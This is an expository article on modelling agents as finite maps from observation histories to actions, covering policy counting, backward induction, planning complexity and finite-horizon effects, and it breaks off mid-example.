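# Modelling an agent as a finite map from observation histories to actions

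## What does it mean to model an agent as a finite map?

In artificial intelligence, decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. One simple way to model an agent is to list the action it would take next after every sequence of observations it might receive. If the agent acts only a limited number of times, and its observations and actions come from finite sets, the list is also finite, and in principle we could write it out as a table. The table describes the agent's behaviour completely but leaves out whatever produces that behaviour, such as a nervous system or a program.

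Researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) call the map from histories to actions a policy, and game theorists call it a strategy. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, called it the agent function and described this way of modelling agents as fairly standard, citing Genesereth and Nilsson's 1987 work.

### The interaction loop

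The model consists of an agent and its environment, which is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations, possibly at random. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, the actions A and the observations O, each with at least two members. An agent needs at least two possible actions to have a choice, and at least two possible observations to learn anything from receiving one.

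The agent and the environment interact in numbered steps. At step 1 the agent acts without having observed anything, and the environment returns an observation. At step 2 the agent acts again, and this action may depend on that observation. This continues until step T, the time horizon, when the agent takes its last action. An observation that arrived after that could not affect any of its actions, so the agent uses at most T − 1 observations.

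Authors differ on whether the agent acts or observes first. Abel and colleagues let the agent act first and say that they do so purely for convenience. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, a common source for the model, the agent observes first. The choice changes the size of the agent's table. If there are two possible observations and the agent acts twice, the table needs three entries when the agent acts first and six when it observes first.

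An observation history is the sequence of observations received so far. Before the first action it is empty. A policy, written π, assigns one action to every observation history of length 0, 1, and so on up to T − 1:

π : O^0 ∪ O^1 ∪ … ∪ O^(T−1) → A

Here O^t is the set of all sequences of t observations. The number of histories at which the agent must act is N = 1 + |O| + … + |O|^(T−1), which equals (|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1) when O contains at least two observations. The policy space is the set of all policies for a given O, A and T.

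Abel and colleagues describe the environment similarly, as a map from histories that end in an action to probabilities over the next observation. Swapping the sets A and O therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Russell and Subramanian also describe the environment's internal structure. Their environment has a state, a rule that produces the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines which part of the state the agent perceives. The definition of a policy is the same in both accounts because the agent receives only the observations.

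### The copying task

Let the environment be a fair coin with sides 0 and 1, and let the agent have two actions, also called 0 and 1. The actions do not affect the coin. The agent's first action does not count, and after that it should always repeat the latest flip. With T = 2, the agent acts once, sees one flip and acts again. It succeeds if its second action equals the flip.

This agent must act at three observation histories: the empty one, 0 and 1. At each, it takes one of two actions, so the policy space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members. We can write each policy as three digits, which give the first action, the action after seeing 0, and the action after seeing 1.

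| Policy | First action | Action after 0 | Action after 1 | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | half the time |
| **001** | 0 | 0 | 1 | **always** |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | half the time |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | half the time |
| **101** | 1 | 0 | 1 | **always** |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | half the time |

The two successful policies, 001 and 101, differ only in the first action. Policies 010 and 110 always give the opposite of the flip, so they depend on the observation as closely as the successful ones do. The remaining four give the same second action whatever the coin shows. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks call such an unconditional sequence of actions a straight-line plan in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1999). An agent without informative observations can carry out only plans of this kind.

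The table lists observations and omits the agent's own past actions, although Boutilier and colleagues define a policy on the fuller record in which the two alternate. The copying task has five of these action-observation histories: the empty one, and four pairs of a first action and a flip. Two choices at each give 2^5 = 32 maps, four for every row of the table. The four maps for a given row behave identically, because a policy whose first action is 0, for example, never reaches a history that begins with the action 1 and so never uses its entries for those histories. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, a study of teams of agents that see only part of their surroundings, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) conclude more generally that observation histories suffice for an agent that acts deterministically, since it can work out what it did from what it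 observed.

### The map and the code

A computer that behaves as row 001 prescribes has to run some program. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which is the abstract map from observation sequences to actions, from the agent program, which is a concrete implementation of that function running on a physical machine. They note that an outsider can recover the function without opening the machine by trying every possible sequence of percepts (their word for observations) and recording what the agent does. For a deterministic agent in the copying task, two trials are enough, one with each side of the coin, provided the experimenter can restart the agent in between.

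The first program in Russell and Norvig's chapter is the table-driven agent. It runs each time a percept arrives, taking that percept as input and returning one action. It keeps two pieces of data between runs: the sequence of percepts so far, which starts empty, and a table, which the designer must fill in beforehand with an action for every percept sequence. On each run, the program appends the new percept to the stored sequence, looks up that sequence in the table, and returns the action it finds. It has to store the sequence because it receives only the current percept, whereas the agent function takes the whole history as input.

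Here is a version for policy 001. Since the agent acts before it has seen anything, the first call carries a blank.

```
seen = []
table = {"": 0, "0": 0, "1": 1}

def act(observation):
    seen.append(observation)
    return table["".join(seen)]
```

Suppose the coin lands on 1. On the first call the stored sequence contains only the blank, and the table gives 0. On the second call the sequence has become "1", and the table gives 1. The next program has no table and no memory:

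```
def act(observation):
    if observation == "":
        return 0
    return int(observation)
```

Both programs return 0 at the empty history, 0 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. They therefore compute the same policy, and nobody could tell them apart by their actions within two steps. They would behave differently only if somebody raised T to 3, because the first program would then look up keys such as "01" that its table lacks, while the second would go on copying. It is easy to write other programs for the same row, such as one that computes the opposite of the flip and then reverses it.

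Russell and Norvig illustrate the same contrast with a vacuum cleaner that perceives which of two squares it occupies and whether that square is dirty. Its table lists every sequence of such percepts. Their program for the same behaviour has three rules: suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move right from the left square and left from the right square. The program is shorter than the table mostly because it ignores the past. The difference in size matters in practice because the table grows so fast with the horizon that nobody could store the one for chess.

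Russell and Subramanian describe a program l, running on a machine M, that takes in a percept, updates an internal state and emits an action. Running the program on every possible percept sequence defines an agent function, which they write Agent(l, M). Each program has exactly one such function on a given machine, but many programs may share a function, and some functions have no program that is fast enough for the machine.

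### Policies that use chance

The eight policies in the table are deterministic, meaning that the history determines the action. "Policy" without a qualifier means a deterministic policy. Oliehoek and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can also randomise. A stochastic policy, which game theorists call behavioural, gives a probability for each action at each history, and the agent draws a new action at every step. A mixed policy is a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The agent draws one at the start and follows it to the end.

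Suppose an agent in the copying task tosses a private coin beforehand and follows 001 on one result and 110 on the other. It will copy the flip it observes if its first action was 0 and reverse it if its first action was 1. A stochastic policy can reproduce this behaviour only if its probabilities may depend on the agent's own first action. Given the observed flip alone, each second action has probability one half, but an agent that randomised at those odds would sometimes play 0, see a 1 and play 0 again, which the original agent never does. This is why Oliehoek and colleagues define stochastic policies on action-observation histories, even though observation histories are enough for deterministic ones. Under this definition there are infinitely many stochastic policies, since any five probabilities, one for each action-observation history, specify one.

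Harold Kuhn established the general relation in 1953. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states it as follows: a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) defines perfect recall as a player remembering, whenever it has to move, everything it knew and did at its earlier moves, so the agent that forgot its own first action did not have perfect recall.

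Deterministic policies are enough for many purposes. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that in their setting, where a team shares one reward and its planners know how the environment works, at least one of the best joint policies is deterministic. But Russell and Norvig point out that random behaviour can be rational against an opponent because it is hard to predict.

### A policy without rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is usually discussed together with a reward to maximise. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for agents built on language models, is typical. Its formal definition of an agent includes past rewards in the history, along with observations and actions, and the agent's objective is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less.

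In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair asks whether a system that reliably steers the world towards some outcome must have a particular internal structure, with a model of the world, a planning component and a representation of what it values. He reserves the word "agent" for systems with that structure. He calls a system that may or may not have it a "policy", because it has essentially the same inputs and outputs as a policy in reinforcement learning, but he warns readers not to carry over assumptions about rewards, discounting or observability.

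The bare usage is less of a departure than it may look. Boutilier and colleagues, who do use rewards, first define a policy as a map from observable histories to actions, and only then define its expected value. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to both the agent and the environment, a statement of the designer's problem. Likewise, the task determines how the last column of the copying task's table judges each policy. Changing the task to "always answer with the opposite of the flip" would change the verdicts but leave the eight policies the same.

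A policy can describe an agent that learns, but it doesn't imply learning. In a longer copying task, for example, an agent might answer 0 to everything until it has seen two 1s, and copy from then on. An onlooker might say that it had learned the rule, but the map that describes it never changes. The map has different entries for histories that contain at least two 1s and histories that don't.

This definition counts many systems as agents. Russell and Norvig observe that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", although this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis. Abel and colleagues want a narrower test, and speculate that a system is an agent only if its observations influence its actions and its actions influence its observations. None of the eight policies meets this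 condition when it faces a coin, not even the two that succeed, because the agent's actions don't affect the flips. All eight still count as agents under the finite-map definition.

### What the model assumes

Time in the model is discrete, and the agent takes exactly one action per step. Russell and Norvig class taxi driving, by contrast, as continuous in both time and actions. Because thinking also takes time, Russell and Subramanian include a null action, which the agent function returns while the program is still computing. Slow deliberation therefore appears in the map as a series of steps on which the agent does nothing.

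The sets of observations and actions are finite. For digital equipment this is a minor restriction in principle, since even a camera delivers one of finitely many images, though engineers usually treat its readings as continuous. Oliehoek and colleagues assume finite sets because infinite ones are very hard to handle even with a single agent. They also assume that every action is available at every step. Boutilier and colleagues explain that a model can meet this assumption by treating an action that is impossible in some situation as one that the agent attempts without effect.

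A fixed boundary separates the agent from the environment, and only actions and observations cross it. Altair says that his setting is not embedded agency, in which the agent is part of the world it acts on. The boundary lets us describe the agent apart from any particular environment. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three objects that share one interface: the environment, which yields observations given actions; the agent, which yields actions given observations; and the joint process that results when the two run together. Different agents can produce the same joint process. If the fair coin is replaced with one that always lands on 1, policies 001 and 011 produce the same record every time: action 0, flip 1, action 1. They are still different maps, because they differ in what the agent would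 do after a 0.

Finally, the agent has perfect recall. A policy may give different actions after any two different histories, however long ago they diverged, so the agent must be able to tell all histories apart. This memory is easy to overlook because, as *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) makes clear, such definitions leave the memory update implicit in adding an item to a list. The table-driven agent does this explicitly with its "append" instruction. Many policies need far less memory. For example, the second program for 001 stored nothing and copied the flip every time.

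## How many policies are there?

The number of policies is finite and depends on how many histories the agent must act at and how many actions are available at each.

### From histories to policies

The agent starts at a single history, the empty one. Each new observation can take |O| values, so it turns every history into |O| longer ones. The agent therefore faces |O| possible histories at its second action, |O|² at its third and |O|^(T−1) at its last. Adding these up gives N:

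N = 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(T−1)

Multiplying both sides by |O| gives |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^T. Subtracting the original sum cancels everything except the last term and the first, which leaves (|O| − 1)N = |O|^T − 1. Dividing by |O| − 1 gives the formula for N.

A policy assigns one of |A| actions to each of these histories. The choices are independent, since the action the agent would take after seeing 0 puts no limit on the action it would take after seeing 1, or after any longer history. We therefore multiply |A| by itself N times:

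number of policies = |A|^N = |A|^((|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1))

The copying task has two observations and two actions, so N = 2^T − 1 and the number of policies is 2^(2^T − 1).

| Time horizon T | Histories before the last action | All histories, N | Policies, 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

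An extra observation usually adds far more policies than an extra action. With two actions, two observations and T = 5, there are 31 histories and about 2 × 10^9 policies. Adding a third action raises the count to about 6 × 10^14, because the agent has three options at each history. Adding a third observation instead raises it to about 3 × 10^36, because there are then 121 histories.

### Doubly exponential growth

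The number of histories in the copying task grows exponentially, about doubling with each step. The number of policies has the number of histories as its exponent, and Oliehoek and colleagues call such growth doubly exponential in the horizon. The number of digits in the policy count therefore grows exponentially, from 308 at T = 10 to 617 at T = 11 and 1,233 at T = 12.

Drawing a policy as a tree makes it easier to see why. Here is the policy for T = 3 that starts with 0 and then copies the latest flip. Each entry gives the flips seen so far and the action, separated by a colon.

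```
before any flip              none: 0
                           /         \
after one flip          0: 0          1: 1
                        /  \          /  \
after two flips     00: 0  01: 1  10: 0  11: 1
```

The agent starts at the top and moves down one branch with each observation. In each run it visits three of the seven entries, one in each row. The other four specify what it would have done if the coin had landed differently.

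Below the top entry hang two smaller trees, one for each result of the first flip, and each is a complete policy for the two remaining actions. To build a policy for T + 1 steps, then, we choose a first action and attach any T-step policy to each possible observation. If P(T) is the number of policies for horizon T,

P(T + 1) = |A| × P(T)^|O|

With one step there are two policies, one for each action. For two, three and four steps, the formula gives 2 × 2² = 8, 2 × 8² = 128 and 2 × 128² = 32,768, as in the table. Each extra step squares the count and doubles the result. With ten possible observations, each extra step would raise the count to the tenth power instead of squaring it.

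Oliehoek and colleagues give this recursion when describing a planning method that Hansen and colleagues published in 2004. The method builds trees backwards, starting with the single actions available at the last step. In each round, it joins the existing trees under a new first action. Because the sets of trees soon become unmanageable, it discards any tree that could not be the best choice in any situation the agent might face.

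### Counting the agent's own actions as well

In an action-observation history, each step adds one of |A| actions and one of |O| observations, so there are (|A||O|)^t histories after t observations. The total across all T steps is ((|A||O|)^T − 1)/(|A||O| − 1), and the number of maps from these histories to actions is

|A|^(((|A||O|)^T − 1)/(|A||O| − 1))

In the copying task with T = 3, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 such histories and therefore 2^21 = 2,097,152 maps, compared with 128 policies under the smaller count. At T = 10, the number of maps has more than 105,000 digits.

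Oliehoek and colleagues begin with the larger count and then reduce it, because a deterministic agent can work out its past actions from its observations. Suppose an agent follows the tree above and remembers only that the coin landed on 1 and then on 0. The policy prescribes 0 at the start and 1 after a flip of 1, so the agent's first two actions must have been 0 and 1. The full record is therefore action 0, flip 1, action 1, flip 0. The same reasoning works for any deterministic policy and any number of steps, because the actions recovered so far, together with the observations, determine the next action.

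After t observations, the agent can be at only |O|^t of the (|A||O|)^t action-observation histories. For T = 3 in the copying task, a policy can reach 7 of the 21 histories. There are 2^14 = 16,384 ways to fill in the entries at the other 14, so each of the 128 policies corresponds to that many maps, which accounts for all 2,097,152 maps.

This reduction assumes that the agent always carries out the action its policy prescribes. If it sometimes pressed the wrong button and noticed, it could reach one of the 14 other histories, and the policy's entry for that history would matter.

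The environment may rule out further histories, as when a coin always lands on 1. The total |A|^N still counts policies that differ only at those histories separately, because it depends only on the observations, the actions and the horizon. The policy space therefore stays the same when we move an agent from one environment to another.

### The tiger problem

Researchers often test planning methods on a small puzzle about a tiger. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a two-agent version, which Nair and colleagues adapted in 2003 from a puzzle for one agent. The agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a treasure is behind the other. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens, and then hears a sound from the left or the right. When both agents listen, each has an independent 85% chance of hearing the sound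 from the tiger's side, so both hear it correctly about 72% of the time.

Opening the treasure's door earns a reward, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty. Once either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again and the process continues. The agents do not observe the tiger's attacks. If they did, each would need a third possible observation, and the policy space would be larger.

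Each agent has three actions and two observations. One policy for T = 3 is to listen twice, then open the door opposite the sounds if both came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. If the other agent has also only listened, two matching sounds make it about 97% likely that the tiger is on that side. The table gives the number of policies for T = 3 and other horizons.

| T | Observation histories | Policies for one agent | Pairs of policies | Action-observation histories | Maps on those histories |
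|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 | 43 | about 3 × 10^20 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 205,891,132,094,649 | 259 | about 4 × 10^123 |

The number 2,187, or 3^7, appears twice by coincidence. There are seven observation histories when T = 3 and seven action-observation histories when T = 2: the empty one and six pairs of an action and a sound. A policy that begins by listening can't reach the four pairs that begin with opening a door. There are 3^4 = 81 ways to fill in those entries, and 27 × 81 = 2,187.

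Any policy for the first agent can go with any policy for the second, so the number of pairs is the square of the number of policies. For n agents with the same actions and observations, there are |A|^(nN) joint policies. Evaluating every pair would in principle find the best one, but this soon becomes impractical as the horizon grows.

Two agents that each hear only their own sound have fewer policies between them than a single controller that hears both sounds and chooses both actions. With nine joint actions and four joint observations, the controller would face five histories for T = 2 and so have 9^5 = 59,049 policies. The pair can carry out only 729 of these, because the rest require at least one agent to respond to a sound that only the other heard.

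### Chess and an automated taxi

The best-known figures for realistic tasks come from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th ed., 2021). It gives at least 10^150 entries for the chess table, compared with fewer than 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For an automated taxi that drives for one hour, it gives more than 10^600,000,000,000 entries.

The taxi figure is based on video from a single camera. Each frame has 1080 × 720 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, or about 18.7 million bits, so there are about 2^18,700,000 possible frames. At 30 frames per second, an hour of video has 108,000 frames, so there are 2 to the power of about 2 trillion possible hour-long videos, or 10 to the power of just over 600 billion. Nearly all of the table's entries are for these full-length videos, because there are far fewer shorter histories. Russell and Norvig say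 that such a car typically has eight cameras, which would make the exponent about eight times as large.

The figure depends on the camera, so it has changed between editions. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) assumed a camera that delivered 50 megabytes per second and gave the table 2^(60 × 60 × 50 million) entries. That exponent is the number of bytes in an hour of video, but the number of possible videos depends on the number of bits, which is eight times as large. The chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from an edition between these two, uses a camera that delivers 27 megabytes per second.

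These figures count the entries in one agent's table, so they are values of N, not |A|^N. If a chess table has 10^150 entries and we allow only two moves at each, there are 2^(10^150) ways to fill it in, a number with about 3 × 10^149 digits.

Russell and Norvig's sum also starts later than the one for N, because their agent observes first and needs no entry for the empty history. If it receives T percepts, the table has |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^T entries, which is |O| times N. The difference hardly matters for chess, because with any number of entries near 10^150, no physical agent could store the table, no designer could write it, and no agent could learn all its entries from experience. *Intelligent Agents* adds that even a designer who could store the table would have no guidance about what to put in it.

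### When the agent sees the whole state, or nothing

The count is much smaller if the agent can ignore most of its history. It can do so when each observation shows the complete state of the environment and the state has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that a single agent then needs only one rule for each step, which assigns an action to each state.

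Suppose the agent still takes its first action before seeing anything. A policy then specifies one initial action and an action for each of the |S| states at each of the T − 1 later steps, so there are |A|^(1 + |S|(T − 1)) policies. The exponent is now linear in the horizon T, so the number of policies grows exponentially rather than doubly exponentially. Policies that depend on older observations still exist, but when rewards depend only on states and actions, none has a higher expected reward than the best of the simpler policies.

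The copying task meets these conditions because the agent needs to know only the latest flip. The table compares the policies that use only the step number and the latest flip with the full policy space and with the policies of an agent that sees nothing.

| T | Sees nothing, 2^T | Uses step and latest flip, 2^(2T − 1) | Uses the whole history, 2^(2^T − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
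| 5 | 32 | 512 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 524,288 | about 9 × 10^307 |

The difference appears sooner when there are more observations. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that moves clockwise or counterclockwise between five locations while mail may or may not be waiting, which makes ten states. If the robot sees the state after each of its first four moves, there are 11,111 observation histories at T = 5, and the number of policies has 3,345 digits. If its action can depend only on the step number and the current state, there are 2^41 policies, or about 2.2 trillion. If it must also use the same rule at every step and sees the state before its first move, there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies.

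When an observation does not show the full state, an agent that ignores its history may miss important information. Russell and Norvig give the example of a car following an older model whose brake lights look like ordinary taillights. A single video frame may not show whether the car in front is braking, so a driver that used only the latest frame would either brake all the time or fail to brake when it should. Comparing two successive frames would be enough to detect the lights coming on.

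A single agent that sees only part of the state can still treat some histories alike by basing its actions on its belief, the probability it assigns to each state. In a one-agent tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right leaves it equally likely to be behind either door, as does hearing it in the opposite order, so the agent has no reason to act differently in the two cases. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a team cannot generally simplify its policies this way, because computing the team's shared belief requires every agent's actions and observations, and each agent knows only its own.

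At the other extreme, the agent learns nothing as it acts. Boutilier and colleagues represent this by giving it only one possible observation, which it receives at every step. There is then one history of each length, so N = T, and the agent has |A|^T policies, each a fixed sequence of actions. The fraction used for N does not apply here because its denominator would be zero. They note that traditional planning research in AI often relied on such sequences, while assuming that the agent knew the initial state and could predict every later event exactly. Under those assumptions, observations give the agent no new information, and some fixed sequence is as good as any policy.

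## What does a finite time horizon change?

A time limit keeps the number of policies finite, though that number may be very large. If each policy has a score, some policy must have the highest score, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member. Without a time limit, there may be no best policy.

### A best policy, and a deterministic one

Suppose an agent may stop at any step, and stopping at step t earns 1 − 1/t points. It earns 0.5 by stopping at step 2, 0.9 by stopping at step 10, and nothing if it never stops. If the horizon is T = 10, the best policy is to stop at step 10. If the horizon is infinite, stopping one step later always earns more, so there is no best policy.

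In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) considers an agent with finitely many inputs, outputs and steps in a known, deterministic environment. He notes that we could find its best policy by checking every possible behaviour, but he makes the agent's lifetime finite mainly because the limit he would need as the lifetime grows towards infinity may not exist.

When the environment is random, the score of a policy π is its expected total reward, V(π), which is the average over everything the environment might do, weighted by probability. The calculation is the same for both cases that Hutter notes, an environment that is really random and a deterministic one for which we know only how probable each version is.

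At least one of the best policies is deterministic. To see why, take a mixed policy that follows π₁ with probability p₁, π₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to πₖ. Its score is

p₁V(π₁) + p₂V(π₂) + … + pₖV(πₖ)

A mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of its deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies scores as well as the mixture or better. In the copying task, an agent that uses a private coin to choose between 001 and 110 succeeds half the time, and it would do better by always following 001.

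The same argument covers stochastic policies, which draw an action at random at each step. The agent could make all its draws before the first step, one for each action-observation history, and write the results in a table. Each possible table is a deterministic policy, so the stochastic policy amounts to a mixture of deterministic policies.

The proof assumes that the environment stays the same whichever policy the agent adopts. Suppose instead that an opponent studies the agent's policy, then places a coin under a cup, and the agent must guess heads or tails. An agent with a deterministic policy always guesses wrong, while one that guesses at random is right half the time.

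Randomising can also help when a designer wants a guarantee across several possible environments without knowing how likely each one is. Suppose one environment gives a point only for action 0 and the other only for action 1. Either action alone scores nothing in one of the environments, but a fair coin toss between them averages half a point in both. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) calls planning for such a guarantee the robust setting. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.

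### Enumeration and backward induction

The most direct way to find a best policy is to evaluate every policy. In the copying task with T = 2, let the agent score one point if its second action equals the flip. There are eight policies and two possible flips, so we need 16 trial runs. As before, 001 and 101 are best, with a score of 1.

Backward induction starts at the last step instead. The last action affects only the reward for that step, so at each history we pick the action with the highest expected reward. These choices determine the value of each history, and we use those values to choose the action one step earlier. For the copying task, we work down this table.

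| History | Value of action 0 | Value of action 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| after a 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after a 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| before any flip | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | either |

This takes six evaluations and gives the same two policies. In general, let h be an action-observation history, r(h, a) the expected reward for taking action a there, and P(o | h, a) the probability that observation o follows. The value of the history is then

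V(h) = max over a of [ r(h, a) + Σ P(o | h, a) V(hao) ]

where the sum runs over the observations, hao is the history extended by a and o, and the value after the last action is zero. Boutilier and colleagues trace the method to Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, published in 1957. It relies on the agent remembering its history, and choosing step by step can fail for an agent that forgets.

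The next table compares the work for longer copying tasks in which the agent scores a point for each flip it copies. The third column is enough here because the agent's past actions affect neither the coin nor later points. In environments where past actions can affect later observations or points, backward induction would have to cover the action-observation histories in the last column.

| T | Enumeration: trial runs | Backward induction: observation histories | Backward induction: action-observation histories |
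|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 512 | 14 | 42 |
| 4 | 262,144 | 30 | 170 |
| 5 | 34,359,738,368 | 62 | 682 |
| 10 | about 5 × 10^310 | 2,046 | 699,050 |

The number of evaluations still grows exponentially with T under backward induction, but it grows doubly exponentially under enumeration. Since only the latest flip matters, we can reduce backward induction to two evaluations for the first step and four for each later one, or 38 in total for T = 10.

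The two methods can disagree about histories that never occur. If the coin always lands on 1, enumeration ranks 001 and 011 equally, because the action after a 0 has no effect on the score. Backward induction chooses an action for that history too, in this case 0.

For teams, backward induction does not work in this simple form, because the value of one agent's action depends on what its partner does, and the partner acts on observations the agent cannot see. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a method by Nair and colleagues that fixes every agent's policy except one, finds that agent's best reply, and then moves to the next agent. It stops when no agent can improve the result alone. The outcome may be worse than the best joint policy. For example, if two agents both go to meeting place A, neither gains by going to B alone, even if both would prefer to meet at B. Seuken and Zilberstein's version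 of Hansen and colleagues' tree-building method keeps only a few trees in each round. Its running time grows only linearly with the horizon, but it may discard part of the best policy.

### How hard the search is

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Here the input is the horizon T, a target K, and tables of the states, the transition and observation probabilities, and the rewards. The problem is to decide whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least K.

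*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives results for problems in which the horizon T is smaller than the number of states and each table entry takes a constant number of bits. It credits the two single-agent results to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987).

| Who acts | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The complete state | P-complete |
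| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| A team of two or more | Each agent has its own partial observations | NEXP-complete |

Problems in P can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the input. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, though they may take much longer to solve. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

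Polynomial memory is enough for a single agent, even though its policy can have exponentially many entries, because a computer can carry out backward induction one branch at a time, storing only the current history and a running total for each step along it. For T = 10 in the copying task, it would keep track of ten steps instead of 1,023 histories. This works only if the horizon is not too long, so *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) states Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result for horizons polynomial in the size of the input.

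Bernstein and colleagues prove that planning for teams is harder by turning a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. Given a set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a grid size n, the puzzle is to decide whether tiles of these types can fill the n × n grid without breaking the rules. In the planning problem, the environment flips coins to choose two positions on the grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile type. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, put the wrong tile in the top left corner, or break a rule about neighbours.

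An agent's policy in this problem is a table that gives a tile for every position, so it is a filled grid. The agents can avoid all penalties only if both use the same valid tiling. With n = 1,024, the environment needs only 40 coin flips, but each agent's table must cover 1,048,576 positions. A single controller that saw both positions could choose two tiles to suit that pair, without tiling the whole grid.

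No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every team problem, because P and NEXP are provably different. A polynomial-time algorithm for a single agent with partial observations is very unlikely but not ruled out, because most complexity theorists expect P to differ from PSPACE but nobody has proved it.

The condition on T matters because a few digits can specify an enormous horizon. The number 1,000,000 has only seven digits, but backward induction has to work through a million steps. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) studies the version of backward induction for agents that see the complete state. If the input gives the horizon in binary, the problem is EXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

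Some restrictions make planning easier in theory. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* shows that maximising reward over a finite horizon is NP-complete when there are several possible environments, all deterministic. Without that restriction, the problem is PSPACE-complete. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

Without a horizon, the problem with partial observations is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Boutilier and colleagues report this result from Madani, Condon and Hanks's 1999 work. It holds even for an agent that observes nothing and must reach a goal with at least a given probability. An algorithm can try longer and longer plans until it finds one that works, but if none exists, it may search forever.

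### Approximating an infinite horizon

The usual way to keep an infinite total finite is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first T steps add at most

γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + … = γ^T/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.95, the largest possible total discounted reward is 20, and the part after step T first falls below 0.01 at T = 149. A planner can therefore find the best policy for the first 149 steps and let the agent do anything afterwards. The policy's total over the infinite future will be within 0.01 of the best possible, because no other policy can earn more in the first 149 steps, or more than 0.01 after them.

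The necessary horizon depends heavily on γ. The same precision requires 66 steps for γ = 0.9, 917 for γ = 0.99 and 11,508 for γ = 0.999. With two possible observations at each step, even 149 steps produce about 7 × 10^44 observation histories, so this is more a theoretical guarantee than a practical method.

A short horizon can leave out most of the value. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, an office robot delivers mail and can earn up to 10 points per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The first six steps contribute 12.2 points, while later steps could contribute as many as 53 more.

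The bound also shows that we can find an approximately optimal policy for a discounted problem with an infinite horizon, if "approximately" means within some fixed distance of the best score. We choose T so that the ignored rewards add up to less than that distance, then run backward induction, which always finishes. Boutilier and colleagues write that even finding an approximately optimal policy is undecidable for these problems, which cannot be right in this sense. The exact question is harder because the best score might equal the target K, and then the rewards beyond any horizon we tried could still change the answer.

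### What the cutoff distorts

An agent that maximises reward over T steps has no reason, at the last step, to prepare for the future. It will use up a resource or neglect a repair if the consequences arrive at step T + 1. The copying task has no such effects because each action is scored immediately and changes nothing else.

The cutoff can also change the first action. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a robot can fetch mail or coffee and then deliver it. Delivering the mail always works and earns 1 point for that step and every later step. Delivering the coffee earns 3 points per step in the same way, but each attempt has only a 30% chance of success.

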